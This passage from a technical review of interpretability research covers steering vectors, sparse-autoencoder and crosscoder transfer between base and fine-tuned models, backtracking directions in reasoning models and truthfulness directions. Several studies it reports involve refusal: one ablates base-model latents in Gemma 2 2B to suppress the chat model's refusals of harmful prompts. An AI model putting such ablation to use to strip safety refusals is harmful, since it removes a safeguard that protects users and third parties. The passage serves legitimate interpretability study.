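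The team then looked along a refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They found one basin for the activations of compliant responses and another for those of refusals. For the harmless question "Why is the sky blue?", they steered only the first token of the response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further steering. The team illustrates this on one prompt and gives no success rate.

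In a larger experiment, Finlayson and colleagues switched the output of Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by steering at layer 16 with the difference between the mean activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia. They compared a fixed strength with an adaptive one, chosen for each token so that the activation would land at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. The last row shows the best possible strength for each token, which can only be chosen by knowing the outcome in advance.

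| Steering strength | Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Chinese tokens, other web text | Tokens in another script, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on 1,000 activations | 68.1% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible | 79.1% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, don't belong to a particular language. The adaptive strength beat the tuned one by 1 percentage point on Wikipedia, the source of the tuning data, and by about 3 points on other text. Most of the improvement over the untuned vector came from choosing a better fixed strength. The result fits the idea that steering can undershoot or overshoot a basin, and the backtracking direction of Ward and colleagues also works only at a moderate strength. But the comparison doesn't include other ways of adjusting the strength for each token,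 so some of the gain might come from the adjustment itself rather than from the basins.

If fine-tuning moved the barrier between two basins, a vector that used to cross it might stop short or go too far, even if its direction were still right. Finlayson and colleagues studied refusal in one model and language in another, so they did not compare any barrier's position before and after fine-tuning.

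## Split, merged and rotated dictionary features

Researchers interpret latents, steer with them and ablate them one at a time, but many different sets of latents can add up to nearly the same activation. A transferred dictionary can therefore fit the target model well even if its individual latents don't correspond to anything the later layers use. Sometimes this mismatch arises because the model has changed, and sometimes the model works as before but the dictionary divides up the activations differently from the way the later layers use them.

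### Rotations that preserve the reconstruction

The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which is an SAE without the rule that sets most latents to zero. Let the columns of its decoder $W$ be perpendicular and have length 1. The latents are $z = W^\top x$ and the reconstruction is $WW^\top x$. If we replace $W$ with $WQ$, where $Q$ is any rotation, the reconstruction becomes

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top x = WQQ^\top W^\top x = WW^\top x$$

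The reconstruction is the same as before for every activation, so neither explained variance nor a splice test can distinguish the two dictionaries. But the latents are now $Q^\top z$, and each mixes several of the old ones.

Suppose $Q$ rotates a dictionary of two latents by 45 degrees. An activation with latents (2, 0) in the original dictionary has latents (1.41, −1.41) in the rotated one. Setting the first latent to zero removes the whole activation in the original dictionary, but only half of its squared length in the rotated one. A linear probe that reads both latents does equally well with either dictionary, because it can undo the rotation.

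Reconstruction alone doesn't determine the latents, but real SAEs have less freedom than this argument suggests. The rotated dictionary needs two active latents where the original needs one, so training for sparsity would favour the original dictionary if the model's concepts lie along that dictionary's columns. One of the two latents is also negative, which SAEs don't allow.

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) use this argument to explain what happened when they repaired an outdated dictionary. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B on the models' own output and repeated this for five generations. They also trained a control version of each model on the same amount of real text. At each generation, they first applied the original SAE unchanged and then trained it further on the new activations.

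In Pythia, the unchanged SAE fitted the self-trained model worse and worse compared with the control. Further SAE training closed most of the gap in explained variance, but probes using only the one, two or five most informative latents still did worse than in the control, while probes using all of them lost little or nothing. The information was still there but had spread over more latents. Gemma didn't show this pattern consistently, and further SAE training mostly repaired its probes too.

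Interventions on the latents gave mixed results. One test ablates latents to remove a misleading correlation that a classifier has picked up. This removal worked less well in the self-trained Pythia for most numbers of ablated latents, and further SAE training didn't consistently help. Another test checks whether ablating the latents for one category disrupts only that category, and its results were not clearly worse.

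The experiment was harsher than ordinary fine-tuning. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on real text was 2.13 times that of the control. Gupte and colleagues also adapted the old SAE instead of training a new one. The spread of information over more latents could therefore reflect either a change in Pythia's activations or poor adaptation of the old SAE.

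### Decoders that match while encoders fail

Two dictionaries can have similar decoder directions without being interchangeable. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained SAEs on nine versions of Pythia-70m, each started from different random weights, and matched their decoder directions between versions. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best match averaged 0.91 to 0.93.

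Yet an SAE from one version reconstructed the activations of the others badly. Its average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative from the third layer onwards. McCann then fitted a single rotation between each pair of residual streams and applied the SAE to the rotated activations, which raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann concludes that the versions learn the same features in randomly rotated coordinates, so an encoder trained on one version uses the wrong directions for another.

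This explains why the encoders fail but not why the decoders match. A random rotation should also rotate the decoder directions. With 4,096 latents in a 512-dimensional stream, the best match for a randomly rotated direction would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The SAEs may all have started from the same random decoder weights and moved little from them during training. This is plausible because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs can reconstruct activations almost as well with components held near random values. The high cosines would then come from the shared starting point and would not be evidence that the models had learned the same features.

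The recovered fit is also weak evidence about individual latents. In a small transformer trained on sequences of brackets, McCann found that the SAEs could explain 94 to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that only aligns the main directions of variation could therefore produce a good score. In Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's activations in two versions was only 0.25 to 0.44 after the rotation. So the same dictionary could explain at least 85% of the variance in both versions, although its typical latent was active on rather different inputs in each.

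A fine-tuned model inherits its base model's coordinates, so it shouldn't need such a large rotation, but long training can change those coordinates. In one Pythia run, an SAE transferred between steps 3,000 and 143,000 had an explained variance of −0.86, and a rotation raised it to 0.73.

### Splitting, absorption and merging

Feature splitting occurs when one dictionary uses several narrow latents for something that another dictionary covers with a single latent. One SAE might have a latent for French text, while a larger one has separate latents for French recipes, French news and French dialogue. Ablating one of the narrow latents affects only part of what ablating the broad latent would affect.

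Feature absorption is harder to notice. A latent for a general concept stays inactive on some inputs where the concept is present, because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) summarises work by Chanin and colleagues that traces absorption to the sparsity objective. Absorption arises when concepts form a hierarchy, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity doesn't remove it.

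Suppose a model represents "animal" with a direction $p$ and "lion" with a perpendicular direction $c$, so a sentence about a lion adds $p + c$ to the residual stream. A dictionary can reconstruct this sum perfectly with two active latents, one for each direction, or with a single lion latent whose decoder direction is $p + c$. A penalty on active latents favours the single latent. The animal latent is then inactive on sentences about lions, so ablating it leaves $p$ in the stream.

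Absorption can therefore make a transfer seem to have failed. If a fine-tuned model writes about lions more often than its base model, ablating the animal latent will affect its output less. A researcher might conclude that the later layers had stopped using the animal direction, even though they still use it exactly as before.

In merging, the reverse of splitting, one latent covers two or more directions that the model distinguishes, perhaps because the dictionary is too small to give each its own latent.

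### A direction that becomes two

Suppose a source model represents a concept with a direction $d$. After fine-tuning, the concept appears as $d + 0.3u$ in some contexts and $d - 0.3u$ in others, where $d$ and $u$ are perpendicular unit vectors. A later component reads $u$ with weight 5 and does not read $d$.

| | Source | Target, some contexts | Target, other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | $d$ | $d + 0.3u$ | $d - 0.3u$ |
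| Squared norm explained by $d$ | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Input to the later component | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Input after ablating $d$ | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The squared norm of each new activation is $1 + 0.3^2 = 1.09$, of which $d$ accounts for 1, or about 92%. The cosine with the old direction is 0.958. By either measure, the transferred direction fits well. But the later component responds only to the remaining 8%, so ablating $d$ or steering with it doesn't change the component's input in either context.

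Computing a new direction from the target wouldn't necessarily reveal the split. If the two contexts are equally common, the average of their directions is exactly $d$, and a difference of means could return a direction with a cosine of 1 with the old one. If the later component is a ReLU neuron with no offset, it would be active in one context and inactive in the other, but the averaged direction wouldn't distinguish the two.

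The same pattern could appear even if the model had not changed. The source model might always have used both $d + 0.3u$ and $d - 0.3u$, while its dictionary was too coarse and merged them into one latent. The later component would then receive 1.5 and −1.5 in the source model too. A researcher could distinguish this case from a real change in the model by measuring that input in both models.

### Two dictionaries for one model

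Training several dictionaries on the same model shows how much they can differ without any change in the model. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, with one SAE per layer. Six pairs had different random starting weights, and two more shared their starting weights but received the training data in different orders. All eight SAEs at the earlier layer fit almost equally well, leaving between 10.90% and 10.94% of the variance unexplained.

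Li then compared their attribution graphs. Each graph here is a matrix of estimates of how strongly every latent at the earlier layer affects every latent at the later one:

$$G = E\,J\,D$$

The graph's matrix is $G = EJD$, where $D$ is the earlier SAE's decoder, $J$ is the Jacobian of the model between the two layers, and $E$ is the later SAE's encoder. The SAEs from both seeds are trained on the same model, so $J$ is the same for both. If seed A's vectors are exact linear combinations of seed B's, so that $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$, then $G_A = N G_B M$, and the two graphs would describe the same computation in different ways.

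Li tested how nearly this holds by trying to reconstruct each seed's graph from another's. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and an empty graph scores 0. Pairing each latent with at most one from the other seed gave a score of only 0.22, and allowing sparse combinations raised it to 0.57. A single direction from the other dictionary could fit only 20% of decoder directions, so most latents had no single counterpart.

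The active latents matter most to someone reading a graph. When Li scored only the connections between the source SAE's active latents, the other seed's full graph reached 0.85. When the other seed's graph also kept only its own active latents, the score fell to 0.47. Restoring the tenth of the inactive latents closest to the TopK cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. A different order of training data alone caused a loss of 0.34.

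If a new SAE trained on a fine-tuned model gives a different graph from the base model's, fine-tuning may therefore have little to do with the difference. The comparison needs a baseline from SAEs trained on the base model with different seeds. Li's SAEs were trained on about 200 million activations, far fewer than the 8.2 billion tokens used for several public SAEs, so SAEs from larger training runs might agree better.

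### Matched latents that never activate

Bal tested whether latents that match a feature's direction also respond to that feature. The main experiments used a tiny artificial model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The model learned to represent 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and counted a feature as recovered if at least one decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with the feature's direction.

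| Active latents allowed | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Averaged over three seeds, better reconstruction came with much worse recovery of the true features. An SAE that can use 13 latents to describe an 8-dimensional activation can fit it closely with directions mostly unrelated to those features. Bal therefore treated the SAE with 13 active latents as degraded and the one with 4 as well trained.

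For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the closest decoder direction, presented the feature by itself, and ablated the latent. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) were never active when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In the well-trained SAE, this happened for 2 of 22 (9%), and both had cosines above 0.9999.

The paper's abstract presents the 77% as a share of the features that met the 0.90 threshold, but only one of the 17 inactive matches met it, with a cosine of 0.92. The other 16 were already poor matches. When Bal retrained both SAEs with a more reproducible procedure, the number of inactive matches fell to 3 of 18 recovered features in the degraded SAE and stayed at 2 of 22 in the well-trained one. Retraining also made the degraded SAE much better, and it recovered 18 of the 22 features instead of the earlier average of 11%.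 The 77% therefore comes from one poor dictionary, and the lower rate in the well-trained SAE is based on only two features.

Bal found a clear reason why some nearly perfect matches were inactive. The artificial model stored some pairs of features as almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE merged each pair into one latent. The latent's decoder direction matched both features if the sign is ignored, but the encoder passes only positive values, so the latent was active for only one of them.

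Steering still worked for the missing feature. Forcing the latent to a negative value raised that feature's output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average in one case, and 203 times as much in another. So a latent can be useless for detecting a feature and still have a decoder direction that controls it. Ablating the latent's direction would also remove either feature, because this kind of ablation doesn't depend on the encoder. Zeroing a latent can therefore miss a causal role that ablating its direction would find.

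In a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, Bal looked for latents that matched 83 concepts, each defined by a short set of prompts. Only seven matches reached a cosine similarity of 0.5, and one of those latents was inactive when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may merge those concepts, or the concept directions may just be imprecise. Bal didn't transfer SAEs between models, but researchers who accept a transferred latent because of its cosine similarity could also check whether it is active when its concept is present.

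### Shared concepts that look new

Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one dictionary on both models. A crosscoder is an SAE that jointly encodes the activations of two models, such as a base model and its chat version. Each latent $j$ has one activation $f_j$ but two decoder directions, $d_j^{base}$ and $d_j^{chat}$. If the norm of $d_j^{base}$ shrinks to zero during training, the latent seems to represent a concept that chat training introduced.

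Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference is often wrong. The original crosscoder achieves sparsity with a penalty on each latent,

$$\lambda\, f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{chat}\|\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. This penalty can cause two errors, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

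In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base direction that the base model uses, but more weakly than the chat model does. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model and one of length 0.2 to the base model, with $f_j$ fixed at 1. If the correct length is $b$, the crosscoder learns the length $n$ that minimises $(b-n)^2 + \lambda n$, which is $n = \max(0, b - \lambda/2)$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the chat direction shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and the base direction shrinks from 0.2 to 0.

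In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a separate latent for each model. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$ when its activation is 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on the same inputs together also incur $2\lambda$. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and a concept that hasn't changed can appear as both a feature the chat model lost and a new one it gained.

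Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only latent, they looked for the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best predicts some quantity $y$ in the base model:

$$\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{chat} - y_i\|^2$$

If $y$ is the base model's reconstruction error, a large $\beta$ indicates that the crosscoder wrongly removed the base direction. If $y$ is the base model's reconstruction, a large $\beta$ indicates that other latents represent the same concept in the base model. Each $\beta$ was divided by the chat model's value, and the ratios were compared with those of latents that both models clearly shared.

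On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. A second crosscoder was trained on the same two models with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch and zeroes the others. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a decoder direction, and splitting a shared concept between two latents takes up two of the kept places instead of one. Most of the second crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. Since the models were the same, the earlier result was an artefact of the penalty.

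The correction also made a causal difference. The team added chat-specific latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's. They did this for nine tokens near the start of each response, where the two models differ most. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap in KL divergence, and the other half closed 6%. For the original crosscoder, the half that looked less chat-specific did slightly better. Ranking the original crosscoder's latents by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

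Even the corrected crosscoder leaves out much of what changed. With all its latents, it closed 78% of the gap on those early tokens but only 59% over whole responses. There, the part of the chat activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different contexts.

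### Small shifts through a fixed dictionary

Applying one fixed SAE to both models removes the differences that come from training a new dictionary. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, also by an independent researcher, did this with Gemma 3 1B. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, and each further fine-tune used at most 2,000 examples. For each task and layer, the table shows the cosine similarity between the activations before and after fine-tuning, or between the latents of the largest SAE.

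| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The size of the change in the activations doesn't predict the change in the latents very well. At layer 22, fine-tuning on refusals moved the activations less than fine-tuning on tool calls did, but it changed the latents much more. The direction of the shift evidently matters as well as its size.

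Even at a cosine of 0.960, the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one has 28% of the new activation's length, almost the same proportion as in the example with $d$ and $u$. Activations also often share a large average component, which raises the cosine between any two of them. The SAE subtracts a constant vector before encoding, so this shared component affects its latents less. Subtracting the average from the activations before computing the cosine would make the comparison fairer.

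Some SAEs also amplify small changes near the cutoff where a latent becomes active. When Li set one latent to zero at one layer of a Pythia model, the set of active latents at the next layer changed in 74 to 89% of cases. Latents that entered or left this set changed 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as the scores that determine whether they are active. JumpReLU SAEs, the type used for Gemma 3, can have a similar effect because a latent jumps from zero to its threshold value. In an SAE with plain ReLU, latents crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the total change in the latents.

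Much of this switching did not correspond to a change in the model's activations. In the residual stream, the combined contribution of the latents that switched on or off was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the activation. The SAE's reconstruction error changed in the opposite direction and cancelled the excess. In a test on subject–verb agreement, Li predicted the latents after an intervention, once with the set of active latents fixed and once with it allowed to change, and patched each prediction into the model. Allowing the set to change made the predicted latents far more accurate but raised the error in the predicted output from 0.146 to 0.285. Predicting no change at all gave an error of 0.237.

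The low latent similarities after fine-tuning are therefore evidence that the activations changed, but the change is probably smaller than they suggest. Applying random shifts of the same size to the original activations would show how much of the drop in similarity is specific to fine-tuning.

### Base-model latents in chat models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) interpret changes in which latents are active as a sign that fine-tuning reuses old features in new contexts. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2 to 3%. So most of the loss of fit came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning.

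The team ran each pair of models on the same text to test whether the same latents were active. They selected the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were roughly 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For these tokens, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and the ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE keeps 100 latents per token, so this corresponds to about 18 to 67 shared latents.

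The SAEs still reconstructed these chat activations fairly well, with a squared error 0.3 to 0.7 times that of using the base model's activation as the guess. A fixed dictionary can therefore represent a shifted activation by using different latents. But the team measured the overlap only where activations had already shifted, so it isn't evidence that latents change when the activations match closely. It is also unclear how far the overlap would fall if an activation shifted equally far for another reason, such as a change of wording.

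A study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B tested the causal role of the latents. It first computed a difference-of-means refusal direction in the chat model from harmful and harmless prompts. It then picked the 64 latents whose activations increased most on harmful prompts in the chat model, and another 64 in the same way in the base model. Only five latents were in both groups. For each group, the study fitted the weighted sum of decoder directions closest to the refusal direction.

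| | Latents picked in the chat model | Latents picked in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts after ablation | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after steering | about 50% | under 5% |

Before ablation, nearly all responses to harmful prompts were safe. The combination of 64 latents picked in the chat model had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, yet ablating it suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the refusal direction itself. Directions from a base-model dictionary can therefore control a behaviour of the chat model even when they reconstruct the relevant direction poorly. This result is for the whole combination and doesn't show that each latent contributes to refusal.

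The contrast between the two groups is less informative than it appears. The refusal direction is a difference between average activations in the chat model, so the latents with the largest differences in that model will tend to reconstruct it best. Galichin and colleagues also used different prompt formats, recording the chat model's activations at the last token of its chat template and the base model's at a line break after plain text. Some latents may therefore differ because the two models were processing different tokens. Running both models on the same plain format would show how many differences remain.

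## Existing directions put to new use by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can repurpose a direction, giving it a causal role it never had in the base model. The base model already produces the direction, perhaps for an unrelated reason, and after fine-tuning the direction drives a new behaviour. Because the direction is present in both models, a researcher has to steer both with the same vector and compare the effects to detect repurposing.

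Fine-tuning can repurpose a direction by giving later components weights that read it, or by making a neuron that already read it easier to activate.

### The backtracking direction

Reasoning models often backtrack, dropping one line of working and trying another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced part of this behaviour to a direction that exists before any reasoning training. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from it on reasoning written by R1.

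They first had the distilled model write out its reasoning on 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran both models on these texts, recorded the residual stream at layer 10, and computed a vector for each model:

$$v = \bar x_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar x_{\text{all}}$$

The first average covers positions 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack, usually at the beginning of the preceding sentence, and the second covers positions throughout the texts. Ward and colleagues tried a range of positions and found that vectors from the 8-to-13-token window steered better than vectors from the backtrack itself. The model hasn't yet written "Wait" at these earlier positions, so the vector can't simply represent the presence of that word.

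Both models read texts that the distilled model had written. The base model's vector therefore describes how the base model's activations differ at points where the distilled model was about to backtrack, not backtracking by the base model itself.

Ward and colleagues then added each vector to each model and measured what share of the words it wrote were "wait" or "hmm".

| | Effect on the base model | Effect on the distilled model |
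|---|---|---|
| Vector from the base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Vector from the distilled model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The two vectors worked about equally well in the distilled model. This held when they were computed at each of the 32 layers, and both were most effective around layer 10. The same vector works in one model and fails in the other, so the failure can't be due to a badly estimated vector. The models must differ in how their later layers respond, or in the activations the vector is added to.

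The base vector and the distilled model's vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is far above chance but still puts them 42 degrees apart. A base vector of length 1 has a component of 0.74 along the distilled model's vector and one of 0.67 at right angles to it. If the later layers responded only to the first component, the base vector would have about three quarters of the effect of the distilled model's vector at the same strength. Ward and colleagues call the two vectors' performance comparable, which does not rule out a gap of that size.

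They also tried five other interventions on the distilled model: adding its average activation, adding random noise, scaling up each activation, and adding vectors for deductive steps and for setting up a problem. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of them. But random noise still made the distilled model write "Wait" noticeably more often, and its output stayed coherent. Reasoning training could have made the model more likely to backtrack whenever its activations are disturbed, so some of the contrast with the base model may have no special connection to this direction.

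### What the direction represents

Ward and colleagues tested whether the vector works simply by making the word "Wait" more likely. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the output matrix as if no layers came in between, and averaged the resulting scores over all tokens that contain "wait" or "but". The base model's layer-10 vector gave no significant positive score with either model's output matrix. Vectors from later layers promoted these tokens directly but were worse at producing backtracking.

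The logit lens skips all the layers after the tenth, so a low score means only that the vector's influence on the word "Wait" has to pass through those layers. That fits repurposing, since a new response to the direction would arise there. It also fits the hesitation features in Hu and colleagues' transcoder adapters, which mostly read representations that the base model already had.

As a second check, Ward and colleagues used the direction as a probe, measuring how much of it each activation contained while the distilled model reasoned without steering. The direction was present in a great many contexts, whereas a dedicated signal for backtracking should be large shortly before a backtrack and small elsewhere. It also didn't cleanly predict backtracking, since the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent and sometimes carried on when it was present.

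Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. This could also explain why moderate steering works and weak steering doesn't. They think the direction may represent something more abstract that the two models use differently, but they don't know what that is.

The evidence that the base model fails to respond is weaker than the evidence that the distilled model does. A base model could abandon an approach without writing "wait" or "hmm", for instance by starting the solution again, and the keyword count would miss it. The count isn't very precise in the distilled model either. GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences it picked out without steering as real backtracking, and only 48% at the highest strength checked. The researchers' own estimate was about 83%, so some of the disagreement comes from GPT-4o. A base model might also need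 stronger steering than any they tried, in which case the models would differ in how much steering they need, not in whether their later layers use the direction at all.

The study covers one pair of models and presents its result as an existence proof. It does not test ablating the direction in the distilled model. Steering with the direction can cause backtracking there, but the direction's presence correlates only loosely with backtracking, so the model may rely on it only a little.

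### Steering a base model at chosen moments

A later study with some of the same researchers seems at first to contradict this one. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) got base models to solve far more mathematics problems by steering them, without changing their weights. They argue that some reasoning models mainly learn when to use skills the base model already has.

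Their method first trains a very small SAE, with only 5 to 15 latents, on the reasoning model's activations averaged over each sentence. Each latent stands for a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. To find a vector in the base model that produces each type of step, they run the reasoning model's texts through the base model and pick out the positions where the two models predict different next tokens. At these positions, they adjust the vector until the steered base model predicts the reasoning model's token. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the steering strength.

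In the finished hybrid system, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs on the same text. When both models predict the same next token, the hybrid writes that token. When their predictions differ, the SAE identifies the type of step most active in the reasoning model, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model.

Venhoff and colleagues report how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model this closes in nine pairs. Four of the reasoning models came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers. Four came from distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's written reasoning, and QwQ-32B came from both. The table gives results for five pairs on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

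| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
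| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% |

Across three sets of problems, the hybrids closed an average of about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper gives 11% for the distilled models, though the twelve results in its table average closer to 8%. The rows for Qwen2.5-32B are the fairest comparison because they all start from the same base model.

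Venhoff and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time for the 1.5B and 32B models trained by reinforcement learning. The full method closed about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. With a randomly chosen type of step, it closed only 20 to 28%. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones made both hybrids do worse than the unsteered base model. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one slightly worse.

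These results show that the right vectors at the right moments help a base model reason, but the title makes a stronger claim. The reasoning model reads every token and can already solve most of the problems. When the two models disagree, the base model may be about to make a mistake, and steering at that moment gives it a hint. Venhoff and colleagues correctly reply that a handful of vectors, applied to roughly 5 to 12% of tokens in the successful hybrids, can't carry the answers themselves. But knowing where the errors are helps a good deal in mathematics, and the poor results at random positions are what we would expect if the hybrid depended on that information.

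### Whether the two results conflict

The first row of the table is the model pair that Ward and colleagues studied. On this pair, the hybrid closed only 1.2% of the gap on MATH500 and did slightly worse than the unsteered base model on the other two sets. So steering the base model failed in both studies on the only models they both tested.

Venhoff and colleagues succeeded with other models and a different kind of vector. Ward and colleagues averaged activations, which yields a direction that is present in certain contexts whether or not the later layers use it. Venhoff and colleagues searched for a vector that would make the base model's later layers produce the desired token. This amounts to choosing $d$ so that $Jd$ points the right way, whereas averaging finds $d$ without using the Jacobian $J$. A base model could easily respond to a vector found by this search and ignore one found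 by averaging.

The studies also differ in outcome, since one counted words associated with backtracking and the other measured correct answers. A steered base model might backtrack often without getting more answers right, so the near-zero recovery for Llama doesn't independently confirm that the base model can't backtrack.

Ward and colleagues say that reasoning models repurpose what the base model represents instead of learning new abilities from scratch, whereas Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, teaches new mechanisms. Both could be right about this pair of models if the direction already existed in the base model and distillation added the mechanism that uses it to produce backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues concede, however, that their low scores for distilled models could come from a failure to find good vectors.

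Nobody has repeated the simpler experiment on a model trained by reinforcement learning. If averaged vectors made Qwen2.5-7B backtrack before any reasoning training, this kind of repurposing might be specific to distillation.

### Truthfulness

Some directions keep the same role after fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions on several behaviours, using the same methods for each. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For Llama, the paper used both Meta's Instruct version and Tulu 3 SFT, a separate version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers).

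The truthfulness direction was the difference between the average activations on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in China". The directions from the three Llama models had high cosine similarities with one another. In the post-trained models, a classifier built on the base model's direction was also about as accurate as one built on the model's own direction. For Llama, the two accuracies differed by less than 4 percentage points on each of six sets of statements, and the classifier using the base direction was often the more accurate.

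They then tested the causal role by adding or subtracting the direction after showing the model four worked examples and asking whether a new statement was true or false. Let $P$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over false statements, and $\tilde P$ the same quantity after the intervention. The effect is

$$\frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

A value of 1 means the intervention moved the model all the way to "TRUE", and 0 means it had no effect. A matching formula covers the change from "TRUE" to "FALSE".

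| Test statements | Llama Instruct, own direction | Llama Instruct, base direction | Mistral Instruct, own direction | Mistral Instruct, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Spanish translations | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Inventors | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Chemical symbols | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
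| Scientific facts | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The base direction was usually slightly better than the native one, and the two never differed by more than 0.04. The difference also stayed within 0.04 in the Tulu model. In each case the researchers had computed the direction from the other five sets of statements, so it wasn't tied to one topic.

This is good evidence that the direction kept its causal role, but only on a narrow task. The model had to label a statement with one word, following four examples. An Instruct model could use the direction the same way on this task and still use it differently when it generates replies to a user in conversation.

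Transfer between models was less symmetrical for individual facts. Du and colleagues replaced activations for a false statement with activations for a true one and checked whether the answer changed. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training kept the old representations of knowledge and added new ones. The later layers of the post-trained model can use both, which would help a direction found in the base model keep working after post-training.

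### Refusal

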